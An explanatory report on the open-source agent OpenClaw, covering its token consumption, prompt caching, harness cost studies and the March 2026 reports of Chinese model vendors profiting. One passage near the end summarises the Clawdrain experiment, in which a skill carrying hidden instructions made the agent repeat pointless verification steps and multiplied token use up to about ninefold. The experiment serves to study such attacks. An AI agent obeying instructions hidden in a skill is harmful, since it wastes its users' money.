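# OpenClaw's token consumption and what it did for Chinese AI model vendors in early 2026

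## What Chinese media reported in March 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that takes an instruction through a chat app and carries it out on a computer by repeatedly calling a large language model. In March 2026, Chinese media reported that OpenClaw had become the largest consumer of tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Tokens are the units of text that model vendors charge for. They also reported that cheap Chinese models had gained the most from this, and singled out Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

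According to the story, one running copy of OpenClaw, called an instance, supposedly makes hundreds or thousands of calls a day and resends everything it has accumulated with each one. Users facing the resulting bill would look for the cheapest model that could do the work, and because the cheapest models were Chinese, the money would go to Chinese vendors. Each step sounds plausible but needs its own kind of evidence, since a count of calls is not enough to work out a vendor's income.

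### Tokens, calls and context

A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model takes in input tokens and generates output tokens, which usually cost more each. Software uses a vendor's model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a reply. One request and its reply make up a model call.

The context is all the text sent with a call. An agent's context is much longer than the user's latest message because it also includes standing instructions, tool descriptions, notes from memory files, the earlier conversation and the results of earlier steps.

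Suppose a user writes to OpenClaw from a phone: "Find the invitation to Friday's dinner in my email and say I'll come." OpenClaw sends this to the model with the rest of the context. The model can't search the mailbox itself, so it replies with a request to search for the invitation. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the results to the context and makes a second call. The model replies with a request to open one of the messages. The third call includes the text of that message, and the model returns a draft answer with a request to send it. OpenClaw sends the answer and makes a fourth call, and the model returns "Done," which OpenClaw shows to the user.

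One instruction has caused four calls, and each call after the first resent the whole accumulated context. A call that does this is a full-context call. If, for illustration, the context began at 10,000 tokens and each step added 1,000, the four calls would total 46,000 input tokens for an errand that takes a person a minute.

OpenClaw has no model of its own. In the Fortune magazine article *‘Raise a lobster’*, Gordon (2026) called it an "agentic harness". It supplies instructions for breaking a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory, while the user chooses an AI company's model to run it. This division matters commercially because a user who finds one model too expensive can switch to another and keep the agent.

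Kimi K2.5 and several of its Chinese rivals are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Several companies can therefore sell access to the same model. Moonshot does not necessarily earn anything from the tokens that Kimi K2.5 processes on another company's servers.

OpenRouter passes API calls on to models from many vendors and publishes rankings of the models and applications that use the most tokens. The rankings cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, so they exclude tokens bought directly from a vendor such as Moonshot or through a Chinese cloud provider.

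### OpenClaw and the "lobster" rush

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He renamed it CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. After Anthropic, the American company that makes the model Claude, complained about its trademark, Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January. He found that awkward to say and changed it to OpenClaw three days later. The older names still turn up in documents such as Moonshot AI's setup guide, *Use Kimi in OpenClaw*, which lists Clawdbot and Moltbot as former names. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

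The software developer Simon Willison noted the release of Kimi K2.5 on his weblog on 27 January, the day of the Moltbot renaming. Because the model came out just as the agent was becoming popular, it is hard to tell how much of the model's early growth came from the agent and how much from people trying a new release.

In China, OpenClaw got its nickname from the red lobster in its logo, and people who installed it spoke of "raising a lobster". Within weeks, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, JD Cloud, Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine all offered one-click installation. On Friday 6 March, Tencent's engineers installed OpenClaw for free outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters (the date is from Huanqiu's *“养龙虾”爆火背后*, "Behind the lobster-raising boom"). Nearly 1,000 people queued. According to *OpenClaw’s China frenzy* (2026), an article in the newsletter China Innovation Watch, some had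 flown in from Hangzhou the night before, and the line included a retired aviation engineer and a nine-year-old. Vendors released their own versions, including Moonshot's Kimi Claw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Tencent's WorkBuddy. A district of Shenzhen proposed grants of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for one-person companies and OpenClaw projects. Online shops charged 100 to 500 yuan for remote installation. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported that the Mac Mini, a small desktop computer that many people bought to run the agent, sold out for a time in some cities.

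Cloud companies stood to gain from OpenClaw's popularity. Tencent told customers in its documentation that the app was free and that they would pay for servers and API calls by use. But the number of installations is a poor measure of token consumption. A Baidu engineer told Huanqiu that users were mostly still installing the software and trying it out, and by about 13 March a hashtag about the first lobster-raisers uninstalling it was trending. The same week, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned companies against putting it on work devices.

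### Who reported what

Parts of the story were circulating before March. In early February, Tech Wire Asia's *Lower prices are changing how AI agents are built and run* (2026) discussed OpenClaw's use alongside the falling price of models, including Moonshot's. On 24 February, TechNode's *Kimi’s Moonshot AI sees revenue surge, secures over $700 million* (2026) repeated a claim from Tech Web, another Chinese outlet, which cited unnamed sources as saying that K2.5 had brought in more revenue in 20 days than Moonshot had made in all of 2025.

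The technology news site 36Kr ran articles on 5 and 11 March 2026, both republished from elsewhere. A post on Futu, an investors' platform, reported that OpenClaw used 7.63 trillion tokens on OpenRouter between 5 February and 5 March, more than any other application. On 9 March, China Innovation Watch published usage figures in English, most of them from TMTPost, another Chinese technology outlet. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) followed on 20 March. According to the accompanying digest, the founder of 53AI described how much less a Chinese model costs for the same OpenClaw tasks, and a source at Moonshot said subscribers had risen sharply.

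Some claims lost their qualifications as they were repeated. China Innovation Watch opened by saying that Chinese models had consumed 61% of "global OpenRouter tokens" in late February. Further down, the same article explains that this means 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens processed by the ten most-used models, which leaves out every model below tenth place. Its opening points also present Moonshot's 20-day revenue as fact, without mentioning the unnamed sources behind the figure. The article lists MiniMax's M2.5 ahead of Kimi K2.5 among the Chinese models then in OpenRouter's top five, which fits poorly with the idea that Kimi was the main winner.

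The dates also fit the popular version poorly. Huanqiu placed OpenClaw's real breakthrough with the Chinese public at the Shenzhen event on 6 March. The count that Futu carried ended on 5 March, and the revenue claim was already ten days old on the day of the event. The famous queue therefore cannot have contributed to either, though earlier Chinese users may well have.

China Innovation Watch reported that Kimi K2.5 became OpenClaw's default free model after "version 1.30", and that OpenClaw subsidised the computing costs. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so this probably means the 30 January release. If the report is right, some users ended up on Kimi because it was the free default, without comparing prices. That complicates the argument about price, because their tokens are weak evidence of what anyone would pay.

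That leaves the figure on which the technical explanation rests, the hundreds or thousands of full-context calls per instance per day. It circulated without a traceable measurement. No named author, log or description of a method accompanies it, and the sources closest to it measure something else or measure nothing:

- Huanqiu quoted an unnamed head of a technical department, who explained that agents use many tokens because they work with longer contexts, call the model more often and plan in more steps. He or she gave no number of calls. The article also cited Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, on a possible thousandfold rise in token use from agents, which is a forecast.
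- APIYI's *Why is OpenClaw so token-intensive?*, an undated guide from a company that resells API access, puts an email task at five to ten calls, each with the full context. That is a figure per task, and the guide's publisher sells what the calls consume.
- TMTPost, as China Innovation Watch cited it, put an active session at more than 200,000 tokens and a heavy user's consumption at up to 50 million tokens a day. These are tokens, again with no count of calls.

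TMTPost's two numbers allow a rough check. If 200,000 tokens is the context size, 50 million tokens a day is enough for 250 full-context calls. A thousand calls would fit that total only if the average context were 50,000 tokens. "Hundreds" of calls a day is therefore conceivable for a heavy user, but "thousands" would require much smaller contexts or a much higher token total. However, "session" might mean the running total of a conversation, which would make this calculation meaningless. Even "hundreds" looks too high for an idle instance. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes the agent as checking for work every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day.

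The March story therefore contains four claims, and any of them could be true while the next is false:

1. A single OpenClaw instance makes hundreds or thousands of full-context calls a day, and so uses an unusually large number of tokens.
2. OpenClaw consumed more tokens on OpenRouter than any other application.
3. Chinese models, and Kimi K2.5 in particular, gained usage because OpenClaw's users chose them for their price.
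4. The vendors of those models gained income from that usage.

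## How OpenClaw's design uses tokens

The claim that one OpenClaw instance makes hundreds or thousands of full-context calls a day depends on how much text each call sends and how often the program makes calls. OpenClaw's public documentation describes both. It can't show how many tokens people actually use, but with a few assumed numbers, it can show what kind of use would produce the claimed figures.

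### What one call contains

Every time OpenClaw starts work on a message, it builds a system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the head of the context. The conversation so far comes after it, along with the model's earlier requests to use tools, the results of those requests and any attachments. OpenClaw's *Context*, a documentation page from May 2026, gives a sample breakdown of what goes out before the conversation has even begun:

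| Part of the context | Tokens in the sample |
|---|---|
| Workspace files | 5,976 |
| Skills list (12 skills) | 546 |
| Tool list | 258 |
| Rest of the system prompt | 2,823 |
| Tool schemas | 7,997 |
| Total | 17,600 |

Tool schemas formally describe the actions the model can request from OpenClaw and the format of each request. The user never sees them, but the browser tool's schema alone takes 2,453 tokens in the sample.

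Skills are instruction sheets for particular jobs, which users can install. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt* documentation, the program sends only each skill's name, description and file location, and the model loads the full sheet when needed. In *Clawdrain*, however, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that a complete OpenClaw installation sends the full text of every enabled skill with every call. The documentation is the better guide to the intended behaviour because it is specific, down to the format of the list. If Dong and colleagues are right, a user with many skills has a much larger starting context than the sample suggests. They agree with the documentation that the context also includes the system prompt, workspace files, tool schemas and a history that the model rereads on every turn.

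The workspace files are plain text, stored in a folder on the user's machine. One holds standing instructions, another describes the agent's personality, and others hold facts about the user and notes on tools. OpenClaw also includes any long-term memory file, MEMORY.md, in the prompt, and its developers warn that this file can grow and increase token usage. OpenClaw normally leaves daily memory notes out of the prompt until the model retrieves them.

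OpenClaw limits how large some of these parts can get. According to the May documentation, it cuts off each workspace file after 12,000 characters and all of them together after 60,000, which is about 15,000 tokens at the usual four characters of English per token. The November version of OpenClaw's *Token use and costs* also lists limits for a single tool result, from 16,000 to 64,000 characters depending on how much text the model can take in at once, so one long web page can add up to about 16,000 tokens. OpenClaw also shrinks images before sending them, by default to at most 1,200 pixels on the longest side.

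The developers probably pieced the sample breakdown together from different versions, because it shows a limit of 12,000 characters per file next to a file from which OpenClaw included 20,962. It is not a measurement of a typical user, but it still gives an order of magnitude, and 20,000 tokens is a reasonable round number for a first call with a short request. OpenClaw already described the make-up of the context in the same terms in March.

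### One task, call by call

A longer task runs through the same loop as the dinner invitation. Suppose a user asks the agent to go through a folder of receipts and make a table of expenses. The model sends OpenClaw a request to list the files, then one to read each receipt, and finally one to write the table. OpenClaw calls the model again after each result. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool request.

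OpenClaw resends the text of the first receipt with every later call, although the model may have needed it only once. It also resends skill sheets. If the model loads a sheet on making spreadsheets, that takes one extra call, and the sheet then stays in the history for the rest of the task.

The total is easy to work out if every step adds the same amount. Let the first call send C tokens and let each step add d. The second call then sends C + d, the third C + 2d, and call number k sends C + (k − 1)d. Adding up all k calls gives

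total input = kC + dk(k − 1)/2

The first term is the starting context, sent k times. The second is the resending of everything that has piled up since.

As an illustration, a long task might have C = 20,000, d = 2,000 and k = 30. The value of C is close to the starting context in OpenClaw's sample, while d and k are only plausible values. The starting context contributes 30 × 20,000 = 600,000 tokens and the accumulated steps contribute 2,000 × 435 = 870,000, so the task sends 1.47 million input tokens. The last call alone sends 78,000. If the model's replies averaged 300 tokens, the whole task would produce only 9,000 output tokens.

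| Calls in the task | Tokens in the last call | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38,000 | 290,000 |
| 15 | 48,000 | 510,000 |
| 30 | 78,000 | 1,470,000 |
| 60 | 138,000 | 4,740,000 |

Doubling the task from 30 calls to 60 multiplies total token use by 3.2, because each of the extra 30 calls also includes everything from the first half. In this example, the accumulated steps account for as many total tokens as the starting context when a task reaches 21 calls. A shorter system prompt saves the most in tasks below that length, while shorter tool results save the most in longer ones.

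Real tasks are less regular. A step that opens a web page may add 10,000 tokens, while one that renames a file may add 100. A large result early in a task adds more to the total token count than the same result near the end, because more calls include it.

The formula also helps interpret the "session" of more than 200,000 tokens that TMTPost reported in March. OpenClaw tracks both the size of the latest context and the usage reported by the vendor. The usage figure can add up all the calls in a loop, and OpenClaw warns that it can overstate the live context. In the example, the running total passes 200,000 tokens on the eighth call, when the context is only 34,000 tokens. A screenshot showing 200,000 tokens could therefore come from a very full context or from a few minutes of ordinary work.

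### What makes OpenClaw call the model

OpenClaw starts work when a user sends a message, but it can also start by itself. By default, a scheduled call known as the heartbeat wakes the agent to check whether there is anything to do. According to OpenClaw, the default interval in April was 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connected through an Anthropic login instead of an API key.

By default, the heartbeat runs in the agent's main conversation, so it includes that conversation's history. OpenClaw tells the model to follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md and, if nothing needs attention, to return a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards. OpenClaw's developers estimate that a heartbeat with a full conversation history sends about 100,000 tokens. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million input tokens, possibly without a single message to the user. An instance with almost no history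 would send closer to the sample's 17,600 tokens per heartbeat, or about 845,000 a day.

Users can restrict heartbeats to certain hours, and OpenClaw skips them when the checklist file exists but is empty. If the file is missing, the heartbeat still runs, so someone who deletes the file to save money pays for more calls than someone who leaves it blank.

Users can also schedule jobs, such as a report every morning. OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* describes a built-in scheduler that stores these jobs and wakes the agent when they are due. Each run is a task with its own loop, so an hourly job that needs ten calls per run makes 240 calls a day. OpenClaw recommends scheduled jobs for work that needs exact timing or should run separately from the main conversation, and heartbeats for work that benefits from the conversation's context. A separate run starts without the old history, so its first call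 is much smaller.

The agent can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second run with its own context. Sub-agents get a shorter system prompt, without the skills list or the memory instructions, and in the May version they received only two of the workspace files. They add calls but not necessarily tokens. Suppose the 30-call task is split into three sub-agent runs of ten calls, each starting from 15,000 tokens, plus five calls by the main agent. That makes 35 calls, but they use 840,000 input tokens instead of 1.47 million because no single history gets very long. The saving disappears if the sub-agents read the same files or do unnecessary work. OpenClaw also instructs the model not to keep checking whether a sub-agent has finished, since each check would be another call with the full context.

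Retries are harder to predict. If the model rejects a context as too long, OpenClaw shortens it and tries again. When a tool fails, the model often tries another way, one call at a time. Scheduled jobs have some safeguards. justinhuangcode's *Heartbeat Token Cost Analysis*, based on a reading of the source code, describes a default time limit of ten minutes per run, a waiting period after repeated errors, and a rule that disables a job after three scheduling errors. These safeguards don't stop a job that runs successfully but accomplishes nothing.

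### What it takes to reach a thousand calls a day

A heartbeat every 30 minutes gives 48 a day. One every five minutes, which users have to set themselves, gives 288. In *Why does nobody talk about how expensive idle OpenClaw agents are?*, Winstand multiplied those 288 heartbeats by an assumed 12,000 tokens each to get 3.456 million input tokens a day. The post promotes a company that sells model access at a flat monthly price, but the 12,000 figure is below the sample context in OpenClaw's documentation.

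A heartbeat is a full agent turn, which can involve several calls, but these counts treat it as one. A model that checks the inbox and then the calendar before replying makes about three calls. At an average of 3.5 calls per heartbeat, an instance with a five-minute heartbeat would make 1,008 calls a day even if nobody sent it a message.

On the default setting, the remaining 952 calls have to come from tasks. That takes about 32 tasks of 30 calls each, or one every half hour for 16 hours. It would take 95 to 190 email errands, which use five to ten calls each according to APIYI's guide. A programmer who keeps the agent busy all day could make that many calls, as could a small business that lets it answer customers, but someone who uses it for dinner invitations won't. Three thousand calls would need about 98 of the 30-call tasks in a day, which suggests several agents working in parallel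 or a badly configured schedule.

Hygaard's *Saving 52% on Claude API Costs with Cache Optimization* provides a rough check from one user. It describes a permanently running assistant whose main session collected more than 3,400 messages in about 30 days, or about 113 a day. That count would include the user's own messages, so the session probably made fewer than 113 successful calls a day, though separate jobs and sub-agents could have added others. Even for this enthusiast, who had scheduled jobs and a heartbeat system, the main session barely reached the "hundreds".

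The calls in the 30-call example average 49,000 tokens, so 952 of them would send about 47 million, close to TMTPost's figure of up to 50 million tokens a day for a heavy user. The match depends partly on the inputs chosen and doesn't confirm either number, but a thousand calls and 50 million tokens could describe the same very heavy user. For an ordinary instance on default settings, "dozens of calls, plus whatever the user asks for" is a better description than "hundreds or thousands".

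### Tokens processed and tokens billed at full price

Much of what OpenClaw resends is text the vendor processed minutes before. Prompt caching lets the vendor reuse that work and charge less for it. The cache works on the beginning of the request, called the prefix. As Anthropic describes it, each request in an ordinary conversation repeats the one before it in full and adds just the newest exchange at the end. The vendor can reuse only text that is identical from the start, so if one word changes near the top, it must process everything after that word again.

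According to OpenClaw's *Prompt caching*, Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the ordinary input price to read from the cache. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price if the text is stored for five minutes, and twice that price if it is stored for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for a cache of at least 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. Alibaba's Model Studio, one of the Chinese services that OpenClaw supports, has a five-minute cache and an automatic one that users can't switch off.

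Under Anthropic's five-minute rates, the input for the 30-call task costs as much as 236,700 tokens at full price, about a sixth of the 1.47 million that the model took in. The saving is largest for the tasks that use the most tokens. Over the whole task, OpenClaw sends 78,000 tokens for the first time (the initial 20,000, then 2,000 with each of the 29 later calls). Anthropic charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price for these, so they cost as much as 97,500 ordinary tokens. The other 1,392,000 are repeats, which Anthropic charges at a tenth of the ordinary price, so they cost as much as 139,200.

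The number of tokens processed is therefore a poor guide to the bill unless one also knows how many came from the cache. Actual prices vary far more between models than this calculation does. The example also assumes that the previous call is still in the cache when the next one is made, which is reasonable in a fast loop but not for a heartbeat.

With a 30-minute interval and a five-minute cache, the cache expires before each heartbeat. If the conversation holds 100,000 tokens, OpenClaw pays to write all of them to the cache again each time. A day's 48 heartbeats then cost as much as 6 million ordinary input tokens, which is more than they would cost with no cache. With a one-hour cache, OpenClaw would write the conversation once at double price and then read it 47 times, for the equivalent of 670,000 tokens, ignoring the little that each heartbeat adds. OpenClaw requests the five-minute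 cache from Anthropic by default, so the user has to choose the longer one. Hygaard tried to use the heartbeat to keep a cache warm, but discovered that it had been warming the wrong one.

Switching models mid-conversation loses the cache, and changing the amount of reasoning or the set of tools can also lose it. OpenClaw puts stable text before changeable text to help preserve the cache. By May it was sending only the user's time zone, not the current time, because a clock in the system prompt would have constantly changed the prefix.

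### What shortens the context

Compaction removes text from what the model processes, whereas caching only lowers the price of repeated text. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that, by default, OpenClaw automatically summarizes older messages when a conversation approaches the model's limit and keeps recent ones unchanged. Before compacting, it reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files. The full conversation stays on disk, but OpenClaw uses the summary in all later turns.

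Automatic compaction starts late in a task. If a model can take in 200,000 tokens, the example task would reach that limit at about the 91st call, after sending nearly 10 million tokens. A 30-call task would end before compaction starts. Larger limits delay it further, and OpenClaw allows some versions of Claude a context of a million tokens. Users can trigger compaction earlier with a command, but the model has to read the old history to summarise it, the next call can't use the cached version of what the summary replaced, and the agent may need extra calls to recover details the summary left out.

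Pruning is a milder method that drops old tool results from what OpenClaw sends, without writing a summary or changing the stored conversation. In one optional mode, OpenClaw prunes only after the cache has expired. The vendor would then have to process the whole history again anyway, so pruning first doesn't invalidate a usable cache, and it makes the new cache smaller.

The simplest way to reduce token use is to start a new conversation for each task. In the example, 30 calls send 1.47 million input tokens in a single session, but 1.02 million when split into two separate 15-call tasks. This only works if the second task doesn't need the first one's history, and people who want an assistant that remembers everything tend not to do it.

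On 14 March 2026, in the week after the queue in Shenzhen, OpenClaw added a similar option for heartbeats, which gives each one a fresh session. Zhang (2026) described it in *Heartbeat*, a note to the code change, and put the saving at "~100K to ~2-5K tokens". The lower figure looks optimistic, because a fresh session still needs a system prompt and tool schemas, and the schemas alone take about 8,000 tokens in OpenClaw's own sample. A second option leaves out most of the workspace files, but only a fairly bare installation would get down to 2,000. Even at 17,600 tokens, a fresh session would cut a day's heartbeats from 4.8 million tokens to about 845,000. The fresh-session option didn't exist when the first Chinese reports appeared, and it has never been the default.

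### What changed after March 2026

The latest stable version in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) is 2026.11.3, from 10 November. The basic loop is the same as in March, and a call still carries the accumulated context. Most of the relevant changes concern heartbeats and the text around them, as the documentation from different months shows:

| Behaviour | April or May 2026 | October or November 2026 |
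|---|---|---|
| Default heartbeat interval | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fresh session for heartbeats | Optional, off by default | Optional, off by default |
| Heartbeat with no one to notify | Runs anyway | OpenClaw skips it |
| Routine heartbeat while the agent is busy | OpenClaw retries later | Waits for the next scheduled time |
| Heartbeat checklist | Workspace file, also in ordinary prompts | Private note, added to heartbeat prompts |
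| Limit per workspace file | 12,000 characters | 20,000 characters |

The rule that skips heartbeats when there is no one to notify probably matters most for idle instances. In April, a newly installed agent ran a heartbeat every half hour and by default sent the result to nobody. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the October version sends alerts to the owner's private chat, and if it can't identify one, it skips the scheduled heartbeat before calling the model. An abandoned installation without an owner's address used to run as many as 48 scheduled heartbeats a day and now runs none. For other installations on the default interval, 48 is now closer to a maximum, since a busy agent misses some scheduled heartbeats.

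October's documentation also limits wake-ups caused by events, such as a background command finishing on a connected device. These heartbeat-type turns must start at least 30 seconds apart, which stops a runaway loop but still allows 2,880 turns a day. OpenClaw's *Automation* records that version 2026.8.1 removed an experimental feature that picked out possible follow-ups from conversations and raised them through the heartbeat. Recurring checks now belong in their own scheduled jobs.

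The starting context has shrunk in one respect and can grow in another. In July, the list of files that go into every prompt still included TOOLS.md, the tool notes file, but by November the file had been removed. It accounted for 5,241 of the 17,600 tokens in the sample breakdown. But the higher limit per file lets a long memory file take up more room, within the same overall limit of 60,000 characters.

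The developers have also worked a good deal on caching. On direct connections to OpenAI's current interface, OpenClaw now keeps the system prompt unchanged for the whole session and adds updates after the latest message, so that the earlier text still matches the cache. The developers' advice on heartbeats has become more cautious. In July, the examples in OpenClaw's *Token use and costs* set a heartbeat every 55 minutes to keep a one-hour cache from expiring. The November example uses a scheduled job that already has useful work to do. With it, the developers advise users to compare their total usage, because every extra turn uses tokens whether or not it hits the cache.

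## Measured token use and users' bills

The 30-call example relied on partly invented numbers. Several research groups have since counted what agents send, and their results suggest that the example was about right or somewhat low. Most of these groups ran coding agents other than OpenClaw. The evidence about OpenClaw users is weaker, mainly Reddit posts and stories about individual bills.

### Sixteen thousand runs of a coding agent

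Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran the most thorough experiment. They used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with the code they refer to. Eight models attempted every problem four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and two Chinese models, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2 (the predecessor of Kimi K2.5).

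Like OpenClaw, OpenHands resends the whole history with every call. But each problem starts from an empty conversation and there are no heartbeats, so the results include the tokens used to work through a task but not those used to keep an assistant running all day.

On average, an agentic coding task consumed about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem. Input tokens accounted for most of the gap. According to besthub.dev's *The Hidden Token Bill of AI Coding Agents*, a summary of the study, the agents took in 154 tokens for each one they produced. In the 30-call example, the ratio was 163 to 1.

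At a ratio of 154 input tokens per output token, input would cost more in total than output, even though each output token costs much more. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's prices per million tokens as $1.25 for new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output. At those prices, the input would cost nearly twice as much as the output even if every input token came from the cache. In their detailed cost breakdown, which covered only Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest category in every phase of the work, both in tokens and in dollars. In a 31-round run that they traced step by step, the cost of rereading old context rose slowly, and sudden jumps in cost came when the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a script.

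The number of tokens a run would use was also hard to predict. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the highest-usage attempt took about twice as many tokens as the lowest, on average. The extreme case, mentioned in the study's abstract, was a 30-fold difference. Accuracy rose a little from the lowest-usage attempt to the next one and then levelled off. The attempts that used more tokens involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

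Human judgments of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. The agents did no better when Bai and colleagues let them inspect the code and estimate their own token use before starting. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. All the models guessed too low, especially for input tokens, and for two of the older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

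Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems, and it had the lowest accuracy of the eight models. It also tended to continue using tokens when it was failing. It used about 2 million more tokens on problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5's increase was under half a million. A low price per token can therefore make a model look cheaper per task than it is. These results may not apply to K2.5, the model in the March story.

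### How much the harness changes the bill

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), by researchers at Shandong University, tested the same models in different harnesses, the software around a model. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines long. The researchers ran five models on nearly 500 tasks, and the cost per task with the same model differed by up to a factor of three, according to Dickson's *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (2026). Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent still solved about the same share of problems. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed which tasks an agent solved about as often as rerunning the same setup did.

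Claude Code's calls were larger because of its opening instructions and the extra model-written text it keeps in the history. A single tool result was about the same size in all three harnesses. But larger calls didn't always mean a larger bill. With GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, Claude Code cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code was slightly cheaper, at 0.98 yuan per trial compared with 1.02 yuan for mini-SWE-agent. Fewer calls or more use of the cache could explain this difference.

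*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) contains a much bigger gap. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source agent, although their success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points. These are the 95% confidence intervals for tokens per solved task:

| Harness | With a Qwen model | With a MiniMax model |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 21,000–40,000 | 25,000–61,000 |
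| OpenHands | 610,000–1.21 million | 537,000–1.35 million |
| OpenCode | 733,000–1.84 million | 1.01–2.50 million |

The Goose figures look suspiciously low for a program that works in a loop. For a complete repair of a software bug, they equal only one to four times OpenClaw's starting context. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the amount of text per turn, but they also mention that the harnesses may count tokens differently. The intervals reflect only variation between tasks, so they wouldn't show whether Goose reports only part of what it sends. The figures for OpenCode and OpenHands are closer to each other. The 1.47 million tokens in the 30-call example fall within both of OpenCode's intervals and slightly above both of OpenHands's.

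ClawBeat's *Aider, Claude Code, and OpenClaw ran an identical model* (2026), an AI-generated notice dated 27 August, summarizes an article in The New Stack, a technology publication. It reports a 70-fold difference in token use among the three programs on the same task with the same model, which is far outside the range in the Shandong experiment. The notice omits the task, the number of runs and each program's token count, so readers can't tell where OpenClaw fell in the range. The figure doesn't show that OpenClaw uses 70 times as many tokens as it needs to, since one very economical program could produce such a gap as easily as one very wasteful one.

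In *The Harness Tax*, published by Portkey, which sells software for managing API calls, Claude Code used 83,000 tokens to write a short Fibonacci script, while "Pi (OpenClaw)" used 8,000. This makes OpenClaw's token use look unusually low, but Pi is a minimal coding agent, and *Claude Code, OpenCode, and π (pi)* (2026) describes it as only one component of OpenClaw. The full program adds workspace files, memory and many more tools. With the starting context in OpenClaw's own sample, even a two-call task would send at least 35,200 tokens.

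Pi seems cheap to run. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) describes tests by Berkeley's Sky Lab of 21 combinations of model and harness. Claude Fable 5 solved about 97% of the tasks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi, but Claude Code cost twice as much as Pi, partly because its first call contained ten times as much context. OpenClaw uses Pi's loop but adds a much larger context, which its users pay for.

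### Experiments on OpenClaw itself

The coding benchmark Claw-SWE-Bench provides one direct comparison between OpenClaw and another harness, Generic Agent. According to besthub.dev's *How Harness Design Alters Coding Agent Scores*, OpenClaw with the model Qwen 3.6-flash solved 66.0% of the problems for $71.50, while Generic Agent with the same model solved 38.6% for $14.50. OpenClaw's total cost was nearly five times as high, and its cost per solved problem was 2.9 times as high. Whether the extra spending is wasteful depends on how much work a failed attempt leaves the user, and someone who would have to solve Generic Agent's remaining 61% by hand might well prefer OpenClaw.

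*ContextSniper* (2026) tests an add-on of the same name that lets an agent find relevant passages by searching a memory of the code, so that it reads fewer files. Its developers ran OpenClaw with and without the add-on on 50 programming problems, and OpenClaw used fewer tokens with it on 45 of them. They were testing their own product, but they also examined the five problems on which token use rose. On three of these, OpenClaw took the same number of actions either way, and the extra searches added text. In the worst case, a problem from the charting library seaborn, OpenClaw took 32 actions with the add-on and 21 without it, and token use rose by 152.3%.

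That one failure also shows how resending the history increases token use. The number of actions rose by about half, but token use rose to two and a half times its earlier level. If every action adds a similar amount of text and the history makes up most of the context, total input grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The square of 32/21 is about 2.3, close to the measured increase.

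Shortening the context can also increase the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to find and reread what was missing. The review concludes from several studies that token consumption depends on the model, the harness and the programming language, and only weakly on how hard experts think the task is.

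Malicious software can raise token use much further. In the Clawdrain experiment, Dong and colleagues gave OpenClaw a skill with hidden instructions that made the agent repeat pointless verification steps. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that the attack multiplied token use by six to seven, and by about nine in the failure that used the most tokens. Sometimes the agent used its ordinary tools to get around the broken steps, which reduced token use. The experiment shows that such an attack works, but it did not measure how many users have been attacked this way.

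### Calls in real use

Experiments start with a task that a researcher has chosen, so they can't show how often people give agents work. Usage logs come closer. *TraceLab* (2026) contains logs from 43 users of coding agents, with 357,161 model calls. The agents' calls took in 54.9 billion input tokens, of which 52.56 billion came from the cache. The totals can be set beside the 30-call example:

| | 30-call example | Measured |
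|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per output token | 163 | 154 (besthub.dev) |
| Share of input repeated from earlier calls | 95% | 96% read from cache (*TraceLab*) |
| Average input tokens per call | 49,000 | 154,000 (*TraceLab*) |

The example's proportions are right, but its context is much smaller than in these programmers' calls. Their sessions were also longer, averaging 101 tool calls each. OpenClaw conversations about calendars and email may be shorter, though perhaps not when people leave them open for weeks.

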